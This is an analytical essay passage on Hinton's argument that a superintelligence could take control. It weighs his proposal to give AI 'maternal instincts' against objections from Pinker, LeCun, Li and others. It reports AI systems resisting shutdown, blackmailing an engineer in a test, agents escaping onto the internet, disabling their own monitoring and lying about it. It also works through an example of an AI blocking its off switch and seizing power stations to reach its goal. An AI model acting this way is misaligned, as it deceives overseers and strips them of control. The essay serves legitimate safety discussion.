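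Being useful to people protects chickens as a species much better than it protects any individual bird. When one chicken has bird flu, farmers usually kill the whole flock, and the industry then restocks. In the outbreak that reached the United States in 2022, the authorities had ordered the killing of 148 million birds at the time of Sentient's count.

Samuel Butler thought machines would find people useful. In 1863, when he was running a sheep farm in New Zealand, he predicted in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected people to be better off under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their wild state. His reasoning was much the same as Dwyer's. Machines would benefit from treating people kindly because they would depend on people to build and tend them, and they would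 have no reason to eat anyone. Butler was at least partly joking, and he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Harari drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of evidence, mainly because he was looking at factory farms, which didn't exist when Butler wrote.

Butler's reason holds for as long as machines need people, for instance to make chips and run power stations. A superintelligence might also want people as a source of information or as subjects for experiments. But step 1 of Hinton's argument undermines most of these uses. Chickens are valuable because their bodies turn grain into meat and eggs, and human intelligence hasn't yet made that worthless. People are valuable mainly for what they can think and do, so they would lose that value if AI became much better at thinking and robots became good enough at the rest. The more fully step 1 holds, the more people's position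 resembles a gorilla's rather than a chicken's.

An economist might object that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or mend 100 pipes, while a person can write one report or mend ten pipes. The AI gives up one report for each pipe it mends, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. The AI therefore does better if it leaves some of the pipes to people and spends that time on reports.

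This is correct, but it assumes that the person will still be there. People need land, food and energy. If the AI could use the same resources to run a machine that mends 20 pipes an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading, and under step 2 nobody could stop it. Something similar happened to Butler's horses. A horse could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed, and the number of working horses collapsed. Many of the horses left in rich countries are kept because people enjoy riding and racing them.

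If a superintelligence had no use for people, their fate would depend on whether they were in its way and whether it cared about them for their own sake, as Hinton hopes it can be made to do. Mountain gorillas have grown in number since the 1980s because some people decided to protect them, helped by money from tourists. Bartlett's bulldog does no work and is safe for a similar reason, because someone cares about him.

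Being useful to a superintelligence might not be good for people. A gorilla in a shrinking forest probably has a better life than a meat chicken, even though the gorilla's species may have poor prospects and the chicken's is in no danger. Breeding would be a slow way to change people. Breeders transformed the meat chicken in about 50 years, at roughly a generation a year, but 50 human generations would take more than a thousand years. A superintelligence that wanted more convenient people would probably look for something faster, such as drugs or persuasion.

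## Whether a smarter AI would want to take over

Hinton bases his hope on step 4. If people's safety depends on what the AI wants, people might be able to build an AI that never wants to hurt them. In The Singju Post's transcript, he tells Bartlett that trying to do this "might be hopeless", but that it would be crazy for people to go extinct "because we couldn't be bothered to try".

### The tiger cub, the assistant and the mother

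The chicken illustrates the weaker side's position but offers no way to improve it. Hinton uses three other comparisons for that.

In his tiger cub comparison, Hinton asks people to think about strength instead of intelligence. A cub is cute, but its owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill him when it grows up, because it could do so in seconds. The point is mostly about timing, since the owner can influence the cub while it is small, and today's AI is still at that stage. Hinton also told Bartlett that the comparison fails in one way. Much of a tiger's behaviour is built in, so people know that an adult one is unsafe, but nobody knows what a grown-up AI will be like. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a news agency report from a science festival in Tenerife where Hinton spoke in October 2026, opens with the same comparison.

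The second comparison is a company whose chief executive is very dumb, probably the son of the last one, and has a brilliant assistant. He says what he would like, she makes it work, and he never notices that he isn't really in control. Hinton told Bartlett this was the good scenario. In the bad one, the assistant wonders why the company needs him, and nothing in the story gives her a reason to keep him. By December 2025 Hinton no longer liked the good scenario either. Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, quotes him saying that tech bosses see themselves as the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and gets the credit. Hinton called this view hopeless once AI is smarter than its boss.

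A mother does have a reason to keep her baby. The baby can't outwit her or force her to do anything, but she can't bear the sound of its crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. When Bartlett objected that this isn't true of all mothers, Hinton agreed and said bad things happen when it isn't true.

A mother and her baby are Hinton's one exception to the rule that the smarter side is in control, but the baby's control is limited. Crying gets it fed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and its mother will have it vaccinated even if it protests. The example shows that the weak can be safe with someone strong who cares about them, but not that they can be in charge.

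### The maternal instincts proposal

Hinton turned the comparison into a research goal on 12 August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expected companies to fail if they tried to keep AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find ways around the restrictions and might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He admitted that it wasn't clear to him how to build a maternal instinct into AI.

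Hinton gave his fullest account in the interview with Zhao. He said the AI should care about people more than it cares about itself. It could rewrite its own code to remove that care, but Hinton argued that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse an offer to switch off their distress at a crying baby because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI mother went rogue, he said, other AI mothers would have to restrain it, since people couldn't.

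The argument about rewriting code is plausible, but it applies equally to bad aims. An AI that cared about people would refuse to stop caring because it would judge any change to its aims by the aims it already has. For the same reason, an AI that cared only about its company's market share would refuse to start caring about people. So developers would need to get the instinct right before the system could resist correction. Hinton now seems less sure that the instinct would last. In Tenerife he questioned whether it could endure in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

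During 2026 Hinton has talked more about who decides what an AI cares about. Lichtenberg reports Hinton's view that people are loyal to their own group and nasty to others because their ancestors evolved in warring bands. Hinton fears that the race between companies to build the smartest AI will similarly produce beings that aren't nice to people. He would rather people chose those beings' character deliberately, and complains in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* that almost no resources go into working out how to do that.

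Hinton has suggested to Zhao that developers leave the diaries of serial killers out of the training data, as a parent would keep them from a child learning to read. He doesn't think this would solve the whole problem. He has also suggested that research institutes in different countries share methods for making AI not want control, without revealing how their best models work. He expects governments to cooperate on this because none of them wants AI to take over. These ideas might make it easier to look for a maternal instinct, but they don't explain how to build one.

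### How an ordinary task could lead to a bid for control

Hinton's case for worry applies even to an AI with no desire for power. An AI *agent*, meaning a system that acts rather than just answering questions, has to be able to set itself sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Whatever its task, an agent can therefore arrive at instrumental goals such as staying switched on.

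One of his own examples, which Ma reports, is an AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that people will switch it off first, in which case it fails. It can choose between three plans:

- Leave the off switch alone. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.
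- Stop people from using the switch. The chance rises to 60%.
- Stop them from using the switch and also take over the power stations. The chance is now, say, 90%.

An AI that ranks plans only by their chance of success will choose the third plan, even though nobody told it to value survival or power. The ranking would be much the same if the task were curing a disease.

The word "only" matters here. Suppose the developers have made the AI subtract 50 percentage points from the score of any plan that overrides people. The second plan now scores 10 and the third scores 40, so the AI leaves the switch alone. If the penalty is 30 points instead, the third plan scores 60 and the AI chooses it again. People disagree about whether developers can build in such a penalty, make it large enough, and keep it large enough as the AI thinks of better plans.

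A more intelligent AI might better understand what people mean when they give it a goal. Hinton says a moderately intelligent agent might decide to cut carbon dioxide by getting rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted the cut for their own benefit. But an AI could understand what people meant and still not care. He says the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

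### Whether only evolution produces a wish to dominate

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accuses people who fear a takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from somewhere else. He attributes human despots to natural selection acting on a particular primate, and wonders why nobody expects AI to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. LeCun (2019) makes the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They note that orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They argue that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct because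 it never went through natural selection.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings ambition. It doesn't address the carbon dioxide example, in which the AI has no ambition and takes control as a means to its goal. By Pinker's own definition, a more intelligent system is better at finding means. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complain that Pinker has argued about this for years without addressing instrumental goals. The evolutionary point also applies to kindness, because if AI has no drive to dominate since it didn't evolve, it has no maternal instinct either.

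Pinker also argued that engineers would add safeguards as they went along, and that they would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". AI has progressed quickly since then, which makes this argument much less convincing.

LeCun also claims that developers can make AI obey. In tweets reported by Futurism, he pointed out that political and business leaders are used to having staff smarter than themselves. In another tweet, he defined the "apex species" as the one that sets the agenda rather than the smartest one, and said that this would still be humans. When Hinton proposed AI mothers, LeCun called the idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"...*. He would hardwire a system so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, within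 guardrails. These include subservience, empathy and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

Hinton and LeCun agree that developers must build in the right drives, but disagree about obedience. LeCun wants it to be one of those drives, while Hinton expects a much smarter system to get around it. LeCun's plan would add the penalty missing from the carbon dioxide example, which in principle is what the problem requires. But his plan is for a different kind of system. Developers train today's leading models to behave well, and have no way to write an unbreakable rule into them.

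Hinton also answers LeCun with evidence. In July 2025 he argued that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). His remarks about competing companies are another answer, because they suggest that AI does undergo a kind of evolution. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has made that case at length. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes it in a talk called *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* and in related work. He thinks AI development is more like domestication, in which people choose the traits they want and can choose docility. But breeders who selected chickens for fast growth also got lameness, and companies that select AI for finishing difficult tasks could likewise get persistence that they didn't want.

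### Objections to AI mothers

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his speech that he was framing the problem the wrong way. Egan reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and that she said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Hinton would presumably answer that people won't be able to stay in charge, even if they want to. Even if he is right, Li has identified a real drawback, because people would depend on a superintelligence permanently, whereas a good mother prepares her child to manage without her.

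Li and Hinton were back at the same conference in August 2026, along with Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research group. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Buntz (2026) reports that Li called AI "a tool" and Ng objected to the story that it is becoming a separate species. Li also asked for "science, not science fiction", which The Current used as a heading in *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*. Calling AI a tool describes how people would like to use it, but Hinton worries about tools that set their own sub-goals, which companies already sell.

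The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio, in *Thoughts on Hinton* (2025), rejects the premise. He argues that language models put words in statistically likely places, and people mistake the result for a mind. He imagines a bicycle with a language model attached, which apologises for being in the wrong gear. In his view, the apology doesn't show that the bicycle had an experience, just as a threatening message doesn't show that a model wants to survive. He also argues that Hinton contradicts himself by saying that models can only repeat what people would say about themselves while treating their words as evidence of an inner life.

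Salvaggio is persuasive about inner life, but a system can do damage without one, so his objection weakens Hinton's remedy more than it weakens his warning. A model that produces loving sentences may have learned only what loving people write, so developers would need a better test of whether it would protect people when that meant giving something up.

*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* raises a different objection, that self-preservation would override care for people whenever the two conflicted, because an AI would reach self-preservation by its own reasoning, while developers would have trained it to care. This seems to reverse the priority, since in Hinton's argument an AI preserves itself *in order to* achieve its aims. If its main aim were people's welfare, it would have no reason to survive at their expense, just as some parents will die for a child. The objection is stronger if care is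 one weak aim among many, which may be all that training can achieve.

Hinton himself has raised another objection, though against other people's plans. He told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people disagree about what is right. An AI mother would face the same problem, since she could care about all eight billion people and still not know whose side to take when some of them are at war with each other.

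Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than instil values in it. Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid the problem by building what he calls Scientist AI, which would make predictions and give advice but not act on its own. Hinton says Bengio's approach has made him more optimistic. Scientist AI would remove the need for a maternal instinct if people were content with advice, but companies sell agents because customers want the work done for them.

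### What current systems have done

The blackmail case comes from a safety test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Hinton told Zhao that an AI in this position resorts to blackmail "spontaneously", which is true in the sense that nobody told it to. He left out that the testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

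Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly that year. It gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. The model interfered with the shutdown in most runs, but in only a small share when instructed to allow it. That looks more like an effort to finish the task than fear of death. The result is still a problem for LeCun, because it fits Hinton's prediction that a system will try to stay on to complete its task even without a survival instinct.

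The incidents of 2026 happened outside such staged tests. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan reports that about 1,200 agents reached the internet without authorisation and that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. According to Ma, Hinton pointed out that the agents had been instructed to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked together and deceived the researchers about what they were doing. In September OpenAI disclosed further break-outs, some after it had added safeguards. The following month it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but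 that it had no satisfying explanation.

Current systems sometimes get past their limits and hide it, which people used to dismiss as science fiction. But these cases don't show that any system has a lasting wish for control. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were hacking because that was their task. It is also hard to tell how common such behaviour is without knowing how many agents ran without trouble.

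The cases also don't settle what a superintelligence would do. A smarter system might better understand the purpose of its instructions and cause fewer problems. It might also be better at recognising when it is being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Keeping the gap small

People could also avoid the chicken's position by not building AI that much smarter than themselves. In June 2025, Hinton ruled this out. He told Bartlett that he didn't expect AI development even to slow down, because companies and countries were competing and China wouldn't slow down if the United States did.

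Four months later he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Hinton and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. By November Kennedy had placed him firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp.

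A person can sign a petition he expects to fail, so none of this strictly contradicts what Hinton told Bartlett. But his message has changed, and not entirely consistently. As recently as September 2026, he said regulation should be AI's steering wheel rather than its brakes, which is hard to reconcile with a ban. He called the leading labs' support for a slowdown better than nothing, but wanted independent evaluators to test their models.

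On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

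A cap that held would weaken Hinton's argument at step 1, before the question of what AI wants became so urgent. But a lab that wanted to pass a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate for a smarter system. If the gap in intelligence were large enough, it would have to show that the system wouldn't want to take over. Nobody knows how to do that yet, so the proposal would mainly give researchers time to find out. It would also work only if rival labs, including those in China, kept to the limits, and in 2025 Hinton despaired of a slowdown because he thought they wouldn't.
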